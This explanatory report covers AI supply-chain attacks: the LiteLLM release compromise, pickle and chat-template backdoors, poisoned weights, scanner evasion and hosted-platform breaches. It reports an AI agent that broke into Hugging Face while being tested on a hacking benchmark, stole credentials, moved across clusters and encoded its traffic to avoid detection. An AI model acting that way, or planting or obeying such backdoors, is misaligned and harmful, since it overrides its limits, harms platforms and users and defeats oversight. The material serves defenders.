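The attacker waited until 21 October to tamper with a release. They first proposed making the release repository fetch LiteLLM from another source, but the change needed approval from a small group of people and did not get it. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the repository's protection and made the change directly. The pipeline now took its source from "Berri-AI/litellm", a lookalike of the real "BerriAI/litellm".

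LiteLLM normally required releases to be approved from a special account tied to a physical device in its office. That week it had relaxed the rule so that it could publish more often, and any engineer could approve a release that another engineer had started. The attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

### Exposure and theft in October

The Hacker News gives the main times on 21 October, and Wang adds when the company became aware of the attack.

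| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the PyPI release |
|---|---|---|
| 11:39 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 to PyPI | 0 |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes the container images | 7 minutes |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack | 27 minutes |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM becomes aware of the malicious release | About 80 minutes |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package | 1 hour 44 minutes |
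| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or repairing the Docker tags | 2 hours 41 minutes |

The PyPI package was available for 1 hour and 44 minutes, and the container images for 2 hours and 34 minutes. About three quarters of the PyPI window came after Machluf's report. The release went out at about 4:40 a.m. in California. Wang says removing the container images took longer because the company had to wake the people with access to that registry. Having someone on call to read reports and withdraw releases could have shortened both windows considerably.

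Four Docker tags pointed to the malicious image: "v1.107.0", "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable", so even users who chose "main-stable" for safety would have received it. Customers who used LiteLLM's private enterprise release did not receive it.

One part of the malware stole credentials and the other left a way back into the machine, as Singh (2026) explains in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*. Both ran whenever Python started, as the malware in 1.82.8 had. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, lists cloud credentials, passwords saved in browsers and tokens for AI coding tools among the targets. The malware also copied the provider keys from the LiteLLM proxy's database.

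The Korean account told victims to delete the malicious files before using pip to reinstall the safe version, 1.106.2. Pip is a Python program, so running it first would have started the malware again.

Martin reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, though one machine can account for several. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing Amazon cloud credentials stolen through it to see which AI models those credentials could reach. Wiz compared this with "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI services on a victim's account at the victim's expense. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

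### How the attacker got past the controls

By October LiteLLM's release process had several controls, most of which dated from the hardening after March.

| Control | What it was meant to prevent | What happened in October |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated build environments | A malicious tool reaching credentials meant for another step | The attacker ran new build jobs and collected the secrets available to them |
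| Short-lived publishing credentials | An attacker using a stolen PyPI token later | The attacker needed no PyPI token, because LiteLLM's pipeline published the release |
| Signatures | An attacker passing off files made elsewhere as LiteLLM's | The pipeline signed the malicious release |
| Restricted approvals on the release repository | An outsider changing how LiteLLM builds releases | They blocked the first attempt, and the attacker then switched off the protection |
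| Approval from an account tied to an office device | An attacker publishing with stolen tokens alone | LiteLLM had relaxed the rule that week |

The restricted approvals worked as intended and forced the attacker into a more conspicuous step, changing the repository's protection and the pipeline. The Hacker News dates these changes to between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC, at least half an hour before the release. An alarm that woke somebody when anyone switched off protection might have stopped the release. There was an earlier chance to stop the attack when the engineers' tokens were stolen on 10 October, eleven days before the release.

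The relaxed approval rule made the attack easier, but the attack probably would have succeeded without that change. Wang points out that an attacker with an owner's token could have relaxed or removed the rule anyway, and suggests that the attacker used two engineers' tokens to leave fewer suspicious log entries.

The owner's token mattered most because its holder could change the rules meant to restrain everyone else. Revoking the master key in May would have closed the attacker's route to the token. Limiting the token to proposing changes would have left an attacker who entered the platform with much less power, even if the company had still forgotten to revoke the key. Limiting the token is the more dependable precaution because it does not rely on staff to notice and finish every clean-up.

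The two engineers' tokens also suggest that some work from March was unfinished. Dholakia and Jaff had made it a principle of the new pipeline to use fewer sensitive environment variables, but seven months later LiteLLM's build system could still access tokens with a maintainer's privileges.

### The second round of hardening

LiteLLM first removed every account from its GitHub organisation except one it was confident the attacker had not touched. It locked its public registries and treated every token, key and login device as stolen. Wang says the company was revoking every token for its internal systems and outside suppliers, even where it had no evidence that the attacker had reached them. In May, by contrast, staff had identified a key that needed revoking but left it active.

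On 23 October, LiteLLM replaced the key that signed its container images. Since 15 November it has signed releases without a stored key, so attackers have no permanent signing key to steal. Signing this way would not alone have stopped the October release, because the attacker controlled what the pipeline built and signed.

On 2 November LiteLLM announced changes to its release schedule and a trial of a version with long-term support. The schedule matters for security because the company had relaxed its approval rule to publish more often.

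Other measures deal with flaws in LiteLLM's own code. A private registry, open since 12 November, gives its users fixes for the most severe flaws before the company publishes them. The security firm Trail of Bits has also reviewed the code. Neither measure addresses the October attacker's method, which began with a valid key.

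## Model files that carry code or hidden changes

A downloaded model can harm its user in two ways, although it seems more like data than LiteLLM, which is plainly a program, because it consists mostly of learned numbers. It can run an attacker's code on the computer that loads it, as a malicious package does. It can also give answers that suit the attacker without compromising the computer. In the rehabilitation trainer, a bad grip model could steal the build pipeline's credentials or overrate the grip of certain patients.

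### How loading a pickle file can run code

To share a trained model, developers save the objects in a program's memory to a file, which is called serialisation. Users load the file to rebuild those objects. Python's built-in format, pickle, can store almost any Python object. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall* that a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object. The loader follows them in order and keeps its working data on a stack, a pile where items are added and removed at the top.

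| Instruction | In an ordinary model file | In a malicious file |
|---|---|---|
| Import | The loader finds the function that rebuilds a block of weights and puts it on the stack | The loader finds the function that runs operating-system commands and puts it on the stack |
| Add data | It adds details such as the block's size | It adds the text of a command |
| Call | It takes both items off the stack, runs the function with those details and puts the rebuilt block on the stack | It takes both items off the stack and runs the command |
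| Stop | It hands the finished model to the program | It may also hand over a working model, so that nothing looks wrong |

A command hidden in a pickle file runs during loading, before anyone gives the model an input, and with the same permissions as the program that loads the file. Pickle works this way by design, since some objects can only be rebuilt by calling a function. Researchers have publicised the danger since 2011.

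One response is to limit which functions a file may call. PyTorch has done this by default since version 2.6, using a short list of approved functions. Kellas and colleagues found that 219 (15%) of 1,426 popular repositories offering models only in pickle format had at least one model that the restricted loader would refuse. Some libraries, such as the language-processing library flair, switch off the restriction so their own models will load.

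Kellas and colleagues' tool, PickleBall, instead reads a library's source code to work out which functions its models need. It blocked all 84 malicious files in their test and loaded 201 of 252 harmless ones, compared with 157 for PyTorch's default. It loaded only 15 of 51 from YOLOv11, a popular family of image-recognition models.

### What safetensors protects

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in September 2022, contains no instructions for the loader to run. A safetensors file holds only the weights and some metadata, such as the name and shape of each block of numbers, and the loader copies the numbers into memory. Hugging Face reports that Trail of Bits audited the format.

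Pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar download threshold but counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Of those 10,023 repositories, 929 (9.3%) contained a total of 9,544 pickle files. The two figures suggest that newer models use pickle less, but they don't measure a decline because only the first count includes older repositories. The most popular of the newer files still had 7.2 million downloads a month.

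A repository can also offer the same model in both formats, and a user who loads the pickle copy gets none of the protection. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4 and Qwen 3 that came with an extra pickle file that only recorded the training settings.

Safetensors also doesn't secure the other files in a repository. Some models have an unusual design that standard libraries can't run, so the publisher supplies Python scripts along with the weights. A user who sets "trust_remote_code" to true lets those scripts run with the user's permissions. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found custom loading code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. These include repositories for prominent models such as DeepSeek-R1.

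Siddiq and colleagues also ran several model scanners on the repositories with custom code. The scanners found nothing in the scripts that run during loading, which is unsurprising because such tools mainly examine serialised model files. General code checkers raised warnings about the scripts, but most of these were about careless programming.

*A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (2025) describes how attackers can also run unauthorised code through configuration files, which set a model's options. It reports that a tool based on a language model flagged thousands of repositories and files as suspicious, though they may not all be malicious.

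### How scanners check pickle files

A scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and checks which functions the file would import. Some scanners compare the imports with a list of dangerous functions, some with a list of safe ones, and some with both. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the hub also shows users the list of imports.

Malicious model files are hard to detect because many functions have both good and bad uses. The Python function getattr, for example, fetches a named part of an object. Many YOLO models need it to rebuild themselves, but an attacker can use it to reach something dangerous. A scanner that always flags getattr therefore raises false alarms, but ignoring the function would let some attacks through. Code in a model file is not always malicious, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes, so Hugging Face added a scanner from the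 security company JFrog that further examines any code it detects.

Attackers can get past a scanner in several ways. They can use a function that is missing from the scanner's list of dangerous functions. Five of the nine malicious files that the scanner ModelScan missed in Kellas and colleagues' test did this. Three others used an allowed function to load a second file that contained the attack. Attackers can also put the pickle instructions where PyTorch reads them but the scanner doesn't.

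Pickle files can import a function by a code number, which Python looks up in a table. Qin and colleagues also found that a malicious file can first change this table so that a number leads to the function that runs system commands. ModelScan scanned both of their test files and marked them as safe. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports that the company uploaded a malicious pickle file to Hugging Face and that the hub's scanners did not detect it.

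### How many malicious files scanners miss

In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) built 170 artificial test files and grouped them into 145 families, so that renamed copies of a file counted once. For 135 of those families, they knew whether the files were malicious or harmless. Their results appear below with those of the two other tests. The error rates cover only files on which a scanner returned a verdict.

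| Test | Scanner | Verdicts reached | Malicious files passed as safe | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kellas and colleagues, August 2025 | ModelScan | 336 of 336 | 9 of 84 (10.7%) | 16 of 252 (6.3%) |
| Lan and colleagues, August 2026 | ModelScan | 67 of 135 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 45 |
| | ModelAudit | 135 of 135 | 0 of 70 | 60 of 65 (92.3%) |
| | Fickling | 110 of 135 | 0 of 60 | 50 of 50 (100%) |
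| Qin and colleagues, October 2026 | ModelScan | 833 of 1,051 | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| | PickleScan | 1,033 of 1,051 | 0% | 28.7% |
| | Fickling | 1,039 of 1,051 | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| | DITTO | 1,051 of 1,051 | 0% | 0.7% |

Every verdict ModelScan gave in Lan and colleagues' test was correct, but it gave none for 48 of the 70 malicious families. Qin and colleagues' error rates also leave out files that a scanner couldn't judge. ModelScan passed seven of their 92 malicious files as safe, and its error rate of 8.4% implies that it judged only 83. Counting the nine it couldn't judge, it gave no correct warning for 16 of the 92. PickleScan's 0% leaves out at least seven malicious files that it failed to scan. A hub or company that treats "no finding" as "safe" would let all of these through.

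False alarms matter too, because malicious models are rare. Verma and Patel's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a JFrog study that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, or roughly 1 in 2,500. In a set of 2,500 files with one malicious file, PickleScan's false-alarm rate would produce about 717 false alarms, and DITTO's would produce about 17.

The real numbers could be quite different, since Qin and colleagues deliberately included harmless files that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe or had not successfully scanned. But the labels illustrate the problem. Hugging Face had marked 21 files in the popular new repositories as unsafe, and Qin and colleagues found no malicious behaviour in any of them when they inspected the files by hand.

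DITTO, Qin and colleagues' own scanner, raises fewer false alarms because it considers how a file uses each function. It follows the file's instructions without running the risky ones, then gives a language model the relevant steps to judge. DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files when it used GPT-4.1-nano, most of them demonstrations that did no real damage, but classified every file correctly when it used Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO resisted this in a preliminary test, but that is only weak evidence that it would resist a more determined attempt.

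### When an abandoned account name changes hands

A scanner checks a file, but developers usually request a model by name. On Hugging Face, that name consists of the publisher's account name and the model's name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when a publisher deleted its account, anyone could register the account name again. The new owner could then upload a different model under the old name, and every program that requested it would receive the new owner's files.

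Suppose the trainer's build downloads the grip model from a small university laboratory's account. If the laboratory deletes the account, the next build fails, which gives the developers a chance to notice the change. If the laboratory first transfers the model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, and the build keeps working after the old account is deleted. If an attacker then registers the old account name and recreates the model's name, the redirect stops and the build fetches the attacker's model. SC Media notes that this version is less likely to raise suspicion because there is no downtime.

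The flaw also affected cloud companies' model catalogues, which let customers deploy Hugging Face models. Unit 42 found models in Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry whose publishers no longer existed. The team registered one abandoned name for each service and uploaded a model that opened a remote connection when someone deployed it. On Google's service, the researchers got into a container with limited access to the rest of the cloud, and on Microsoft's they gained the permissions of the machine that served the model. They removed the malicious code after each demonstration.

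Customers of these catalogues could have received an attacker's model without visiting Hugging Face. Unit 42 also found vulnerable models on Kaggle, Google's data-science site, and vulnerable references in thousands of open-source projects. Unit 42 measured exposure to the method and does not report that criminals had used it.

Unit 42 told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now checks every day for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment. Microsoft has since launched a newer collection of Hugging Face models and, according to Hugging Face (2026), stores their weights in Azure in advance. A customer's deployment should therefore no longer depend on who currently owns a name on Hugging Face. But Microsoft refreshes the collection weekly, so it still needs to check that each update comes from the right publisher. Developers who download models themselves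 can avoid the problem by pinning each model to an exact revision.

### Hidden instructions in chat templates

The attacks described so far, from pickle instructions to hijacked account names, can give an attacker control of the computer that loads a model. An attacker may be able to change the model's answers without that control.

An attacker can hide changes in a model file by altering its chat template, a short program that arranges a conversation into the input format a language model uses. The template runs every time someone uses the model. In GGUF, a popular format for compressed language models, it is stored in the same file as the weights. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added a few lines to the templates of 18 models without changing the weights. When a user's message contained a chosen phrase, the template inserted a hidden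 instruction before the conversation.

In one test, the trigger phrase was "please answer precisely" and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from about 90% to 15%. Without the phrase, the altered models did about as well as the originals, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably not have revealed the change.

The same method worked on agents, which can do more damage because they act on their instructions. Fogel and colleagues gave a web-browsing agent an altered model and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. In all four trials where it reached the payment form, it sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In three other trials, it never reached the form and sent nothing.

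Hugging Face's scanners look for malware and unsafe code, so they raised no warning about a model whose altered template contained only ordinary text-handling steps. Running the template in a sandbox, which restricts a program's access to the rest of the computer, would not have helped either, because the attack only required the template to write text into the model's input.

Developers can compare a downloaded template with the model publisher's original. This would expose the added lines but would also flag the many templates that organisations change for good reasons, so someone would still have to read the differences. Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models, but neither company had committed to a fix when the findings were published.

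### Conjunctive poisoning

An attacker can also change an answer after the model has produced it. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) studied an attacker who republishes an unaltered model with two changed files. One is a wrapper script that prepares the model's input and formats its output, and the other is a metadata file with settings for the wrapper. A developer who checks the weights finds them genuine and may trust the whole bundle. Arif and colleagues assume the attacker can't change the weights or training data, or run arbitrary code on the developer's machine.

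The attack is "conjunctive" because it needs both files, the wrapper and the metadata. The wrapper contains a hidden marker, and the metadata contains two fingerprints. The attacker computes one fingerprint from the marker using a secret key, and the other from the wrapper's text, ignoring comments and spacing. Whenever the wrapper runs, it recomputes the fingerprints and changes the model's answer only if both match those in the metadata. A scanner that examines each file separately can miss the connection, because the metadata shows only meaningless strings and the wrapper has no readable trigger.

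Arif and colleagues tested the attack on fifteen language and vision-language models, using harmless changes, mainly a visible banner added to the answer. For the five models in their main test, the change succeeded in 91% to 100% of cases with no defence. It still succeeded in 68% to 82% of cases when they tried four defences one at a time: a metadata check, a wrapper scanner, a filter for suspicious text, and signatures that covered the model but not the wrapper or metadata.

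The model's underlying answers stayed mostly intact, with scores changing by less than two percentage points on six of seven standard test sets. The exception was image captions, where the banner lowered the score until the researchers removed it. The wrapper's checks added less than 0.5% to the average response time, so users would be unlikely to notice a delay.

The success rates are weak evidence about the models, because the wrapper acts only after a model has answered. The wrapper's decision was always correct by design, and the rates varied because of how other software filtered, displayed or interpreted the output. The effect of the defences is also hard to judge, because the success rate for Llama-3.2-3B fell from 98% to 75% in the test of model signatures, which do not affect the text of an answer.

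The secret key is a more serious limitation because it isn't in the published files, so somebody has to supply it on the machine where the wrapper runs. An attacker who has only persuaded a developer to download the bundle has no obvious way to supply the key. If the developer runs an attacker's script, the attacker could often do far worse than change an answer, unless something restricts the script, as Arif and colleagues assume.

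The experiment shows why it matters which files a signature covers. If the original publisher signs the wrapper and metadata along with the weights, a developer who checks the signature can detect the altered bundle. Arif and colleagues also propose a program that compares the wrapper with a trusted copy before the wrapper runs, but many open-source projects have no such copy.

### Backdoored weights

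An attacker can also teach a model a backdoor by training or fine-tuning it on examples that pair a trigger, such as a phrase or visual pattern, with a wrong answer. The model then behaves normally unless its input contains the trigger. Verma and Patel describe a 2017 demonstration in which an image classifier misread stop signs that had a yellow square on them. The publisher of the grip model could similarly train it to report a strong grip whenever a patient's fingers move in a particular sequence.

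Backdoored weights are a supply-chain risk because developers who reuse a model rarely see how its publisher trained it. The publisher may not know about the backdoor either, if someone else tampered with the training data. New models fine-tuned from a backdoored model can also keep the backdoor.

File checks don't find a backdoor in a model's weights because the file contains nothing unusual. A pickle scanner looks for dangerous functions, but the backdoor needs only the ordinary arithmetic that every model performs. Converting the model to safetensors preserves the backdoor because the weights stay the same.

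Some attackers could use a model's weights only to hide data. EvilModel, a 2021 demonstration that Verma and Patel discuss, hid ordinary malware in the least significant digits of a model's weights with little effect on its performance. A safetensors file would preserve the hidden malware, but a separate program would have to extract and run it. A backdoor doesn't need a separate program, because using the model is enough to activate it.

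A model could also leak information through its answers. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* describes a text classifier that encodes private training data in tiny variations of its probability scores. Someone who knew the encoding could recover the data by querying the model repeatedly, while the scores would look normal to other users.

Finding a backdoor requires testing what the model does, and the tester usually doesn't know the trigger. If the trigger were a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10^20 possibilities. Verma and Patel recommend methods that narrow the search, such as looking for small changes to an input that produce a suspiciously consistent answer. These methods can expose a backdoor, but finding nothing doesn't prove that the model has none.

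## Breaches of hosted ML platforms and cloud infrastructure

A developer who downloads a model can pin the file, scan it and run it in isolation, but the safety of a file that stays on a hosted platform depends on machines the customer never sees. The rehabilitation trainer relies on three companies that run such machines: the hub that hosts the grip model, the cloud company that rents out its servers, and the inference company.

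### Why platforms process strangers' files

Hosted ML platforms run services as well as storing files. Hugging Face, for example, scans uploaded models, runs small public applications called Spaces, and converts datasets so that visitors can preview and search them in a browser. Programs called workers take the conversion jobs from a queue and run them. Anyone who uploads a dataset can give a worker something to process.

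Datasets come in many formats and layouts, so a dataset worker often needs instructions for reading them. A configuration file can tell the worker where the parts of a dataset are, and may include templates, which are pieces of text with gaps for the worker to fill in. This saves uploaders time, but it also lets a stranger's file influence what the worker does. Chizhik argues in *Hugging Face Hacked* (2026) that anyone who processes outside data needs the same controls as for a build pipeline. Like a pipeline, a dataset worker handles outside material on a machine that holds credentials.

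Platforms keep their customers, or tenants, apart with several kinds of barrier, including containers and virtual machines. A container gives a program its own view of files and processes, but every container on a machine shares the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. An attacker can escape from a container through a flaw in the shared kernel or in the software that sets containers up. Escaping from a virtual machine usually takes a flaw in the hypervisor, the program that divides the physical machine, and the hypervisor offers much less to attack than a shared kernel does. Virtual machines tend to use more memory and start more slowly, so containers are attractive for large numbers of short jobs.

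The other barrier is access rules, which limit what each job can read or change based on the identity it runs under. If a job has a key to every customer's storage, an attacker who controls the job can read that storage without breaking out of the job's environment.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on a processing worker. The intruder then took control of the underlying machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Five days after the announcement, OpenAI (2026) stated that the intruder was a combination of its own models, which it had been testing on a benchmark of hacking ability.

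Hugging Face published a much fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The first notice had mentioned more than 17,000 recorded events. The replay that accompanies the fuller account gives an exact total of 17,613 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds.

That total overstates the activity inside Hugging Face, because it includes the agent's preparations on other companies' systems. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the actions also failed. The agent could keep going after so many failures because each attempt took little effort.

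### How the agent got in

The company's two accounts of the entry point differ. On 16 July it described two ways to run code on the worker: a dataset loader that accepted remote code, and a template injection, in which the worker treats text in a template as a command. Its later summary, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), also includes the template injection but describes the other route as a way to read files.

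That route used HDF5, a scientific data format in which a dataset can refer to numbers stored in a separate file. The agent's dataset referred to files on the worker's own disk, and the worker returned their contents as if they were data. The agent obtained the worker's source code and environment variables, which included secrets and tokens. The template injection came later and let the agent run any code.

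Both routes went through the same loader, the part of the worker that follows a dataset's configuration. The two accounts most likely describe the same pair of flaws, with both loosely labelled as code execution in the first notice, which was written within days of the intrusion. The later account is more trustworthy because it includes the exact mechanism and was written after the investigators had matched the company's records with logs they had recovered from the agent's outside base.

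An operator of a similar service who read only the first account, and not the correction, might have banned custom code in datasets and considered the problem solved. The service's workers could still have leaked their secrets, because reading a file from disk requires no custom code.

According to Elastic, a security-software company, the agent first tried to make the worker fetch credentials from the cloud's metadata service, an internal address that gives a machine details of its own identity. An existing list of permitted web addresses blocked those requests, but it did not cover paths on the worker's own disk, so the agent turned to local files.

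### From one worker to several clusters

The worker ran in a Kubernetes cluster, where each machine is called a node. A summary of the later account, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, gives times for the main steps of the agent's spread.

| Time (UTC) | What the agent did | What it gained |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 19:53 | Had by now created a container with access to a node's entire disk | Full control of the node, and then a presence on eleven nodes |
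| 11 July, 21:23 | Connected the node to the company's private network with a key it had found | A route to other internal systems |
| 11 July, 22:43 | Used a stolen system credential | Administrator rights in several clusters |
| 12 July | Joined the private network from its outside base | Connections to 181 enrolled devices |

The last figure shows how far the agent's network access extended, since connecting to a device does not mean controlling it. The agent did more damage with the credential it used at 22:43. That credential belonged to a connector that several clusters shared, and a set-up error had placed the connector's account in Kubernetes' most powerful administrator group. Dividing the company's systems into separate clusters gave little protection once a single credential could administer several of them. The owner's token stolen from LiteLLM gave similar power over that company's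 GitHub organisation.

The agent also found a signing key among the cluster's secrets and used it to make valid identity tokens. Revoking the tokens it had stolen would not have been enough, because the agent could have made more until someone replaced the key.

Several of Hugging Face's security tools raised signals during the attack, noze reports, but the system did not rank the alerts highly enough at the time, so the signals were not connected until later. The company credits its AI-based alert system with eventually connecting them. Most of the intrusion took place over a weekend, and the company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

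The agent's traffic was hard to recognise because it passed commands and results through public paste sites, public datasets on Hugging Face itself and services that record web requests. A filter that blocks disreputable addresses would have let most of this through. The agent also encoded its messages, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after working out the encoding. A company that relied on the plain search would have left many stolen credentials in use.

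### What the agent reached and what Hugging Face verified

The agent opened no customer content except five datasets, whose names and files suggest a link to the hacking benchmarks. It also read operational records of searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces.

The agent used a compromised GitHub application to gain permission to change the company's source code, and it opened a pull request to probe the build pipeline. But reviewers found no unauthorised commits, branches or changes to the build instructions, and the published packages and container images matched their expected hashes.

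Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that these findings need careful reading. The intruder may have been able to send out an unauthorised package, even though none went out. The evidence also differs in strength. A matching digest is strong evidence that nobody changed a file, provided the intruder could not also change the record of the expected digest. The finding that nobody copied data in bulk depends on network logs, and a small copy could be much harder to detect.

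The intruder's aim, which was to find answers to a test, also limited the harm. Forlini quotes Adrien Carreira, one of the engineers who worked on the timeline, who noticed that the agent made every destructive cloud request in a mode that only simulates the result. A criminal with the same access might have altered popular models or deleted data, so the limited damage is poor evidence that the platform's defences would have contained such an attack.

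Suppose the trainer's developers download the grip model from Hugging Face and also keep private session recordings there. If they had saved the model's hash before July, they could check whether the file had changed. They could not check whether anyone had read the recordings, because reading a file doesn't change it, so they would have to rely on Hugging Face's logs and its conclusion that the agent opened only five datasets. Hugging Face advised all users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, which the developers could do without waiting for an investigation.

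### How a container can escape onto a GPU host

The agent at Hugging Face gained control of a node by creating a container with too much access. A flaw in the software that sets up containers can have the same result even when the container's permissions are correct. Wiz found two such flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to a machine's graphics processors (GPUs). Most AI work in the cloud needs GPUs, and containers normally have no direct access to hardware, so many services run the toolkit.

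The first flaw, CVE-2024-0132, allowed a malicious container to take over its host, the machine it runs on. Wiz disclosed it in 2024 and found another with the same result the following year. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains the second, CVE-2025-23266, in detail. Here is how it worked, without the commands:

1. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host to prepare the connection to the GPU. The helper runs outside the container and has high privileges.
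2. The helper takes over environment variables, which are named settings, from the container's image. Whoever built the image chose those settings.
3. One of the settings can tell Linux to load an extra library into a program as it starts.
4. The helper starts with the container's files as its working folder, so the setting can point to a library that the attacker put in the image.
5. The helper loads the attacker's library, and the attacker's code runs on the host with full control.

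A trusted program outside the container accepted instructions from inside it, so the container's isolation did not have to fail. The Hugging Face worker had a similar weakness, since it accepted file locations from a dataset.

The flaw affected every toolkit version up to 1.17.7, and The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity as 9.0 out of 10. Wiz reported it to NVIDIA at a hacking contest on 17 May 2025, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July. CISA's 18 July entry in the flaw's public record, which MITRE hosts, listed no exploitation but rated the possible technical impact as total. Because CISA made the entry only three days after the bulletin, it is weak evidence about what attackers did later.

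An escape on a single-user machine exposes only that user's data, but cloud companies often divide an expensive GPU server among several customers, which puts all of them at risk. If eight customers each rent one of a server's eight GPUs, and one of them is an attacker who escapes, the attacker can read or alter the data and models of the other seven. An attacker who rented one GPU on each of twenty such servers could reach 140 customers, even if none of them had installed anything malicious or made a mistake.

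Wiz warns that an attacker who is not a customer could break into a store of container images and plant the malicious settings there. A customer who unknowingly ran one of those images would then bring the attack onto the shared host. The attack would work even if the host accepted no connections from the internet, because it arrives inside the image.

Wiz had earlier used similar container escapes to reach customer data at Replicate, which runs models for its customers, and at the cloud company DigitalOcean. Wiz concludes that containers are too weak to be the only barrier between customers and recommends adding a stronger one, such as a virtual machine. If each customer has a separate virtual machine, an attacker who escapes from a container is still inside one customer's virtual machine and needs another flaw to reach other customers.

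Patching the toolkit also requires access to the host, so a customer who rents only a container can't install the patched version, 1.17.8, and usually can't see which version the provider runs.

### AI services that anyone can reach

Some intruders get in without exploiting a flaw, because someone has put a powerful service on the internet without a password. The best-known early case involved Ray, a program that spreads AI work across many machines. Ray accepted jobs from anyone who could reach its control interface, and a job can contain any code. In March 2024 the security company Oligo described a campaign it named ShadowRay, in which attackers took over exposed Ray installations, stole credentials from them and used their processors to mine cryptocurrency.

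Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that this was a vulnerability. It expected people to run Ray only inside a closed network, where everyone with access had permission to use it. Ray worked as intended, but some users ran it outside such a network, where it was unsafe. An administrator who checked only for outdated software could easily have missed the problem, because the latest version of Ray at the time behaved the same way.

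The agent that broke into Hugging Face also needed somewhere outside to work from, and found a public code-testing service that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left unsecured. Noze dates the agent's first command there with full privileges to 04:01 UTC on 9 July, about an hour and a half after its first recorded action. Hugging Face later amended its account to clarify that nobody had compromised Modal's own infrastructure.

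An insecure service can harm people who have no connection with its owner. Modal's customer left the service open, and Hugging Face had to deal with an intruder who used it as a base for four days. OpenAI's investigation found that its models had also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other companies' services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two.

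AI services often have powerful processors, run code on request and hold keys to models and data, which makes them useful to attackers as well as to their owners.

### From Context.ai to Vercel's customers

Connecting a small AI service to staff accounts can also give attackers a way into a company's systems. Vercel, the hosting company that owns the skills.sh registry, disclosed a breach of this kind on 19 April 2026. The attack began about two months earlier at another company, Context.ai. Trend Micro, a security company, traces it to an infection there with Lumma Stealer, a program that steals credentials from computers.

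Context.ai made an AI office tool that worked with its users' Google accounts. Such apps usually get access through OAuth, a system in which the user approves a list of permissions and Google gives the app a token. The app presents the token whenever it needs the user's data, so it never has to know the password. But anyone who steals the token can use it too. A long password and a second login step don't stop the thief, because a valid token works without logging in.

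One Vercel employee had approved broad permissions for the tool across Google Workspace, Google's business email and document suite, according to VPNCentral's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets*. The attacker used the employee's token to get in, then took over the employee's whole Workspace account. The attacker then entered some of Vercel's environments and read environment variables "that were not marked as sensitive", according to Vercel's bulletin, quoted in Guardz's *Vercel Data Breach Driven by OAuth Compromise*.

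Some of Vercel's customers keep keys to other services in these variables. The breach therefore spread from Context.ai to Vercel and then to some of Vercel's customers, who may never have heard of Context.ai. From there, it may have spread to any service that an exposed key could open.

A small tool with broad access to a Vercel employee's account was as useful to the attacker as access to the employee, so the tool's permissions mattered more than the size of the company that held them. The same token would have been much less useful with narrower permissions.

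Trend Micro says the breach reportedly affected a limited group of customers, but Vercel did not give a number. VPNCentral reports that by 24 April Vercel had linked a few more accounts to the breach and found a separate set of compromised accounts where the compromise did not seem to have started on Vercel's systems. Stolen credentials can be hard to trace because they work the same way wherever they were taken, so a customer who finds one in use can't assume it came from the reported breach.

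Vercel's hosting service kept running normally throughout the incident, so customers who monitored only whether their sites were up would have seen no sign of a problem.

### What the provider does and what the customer does

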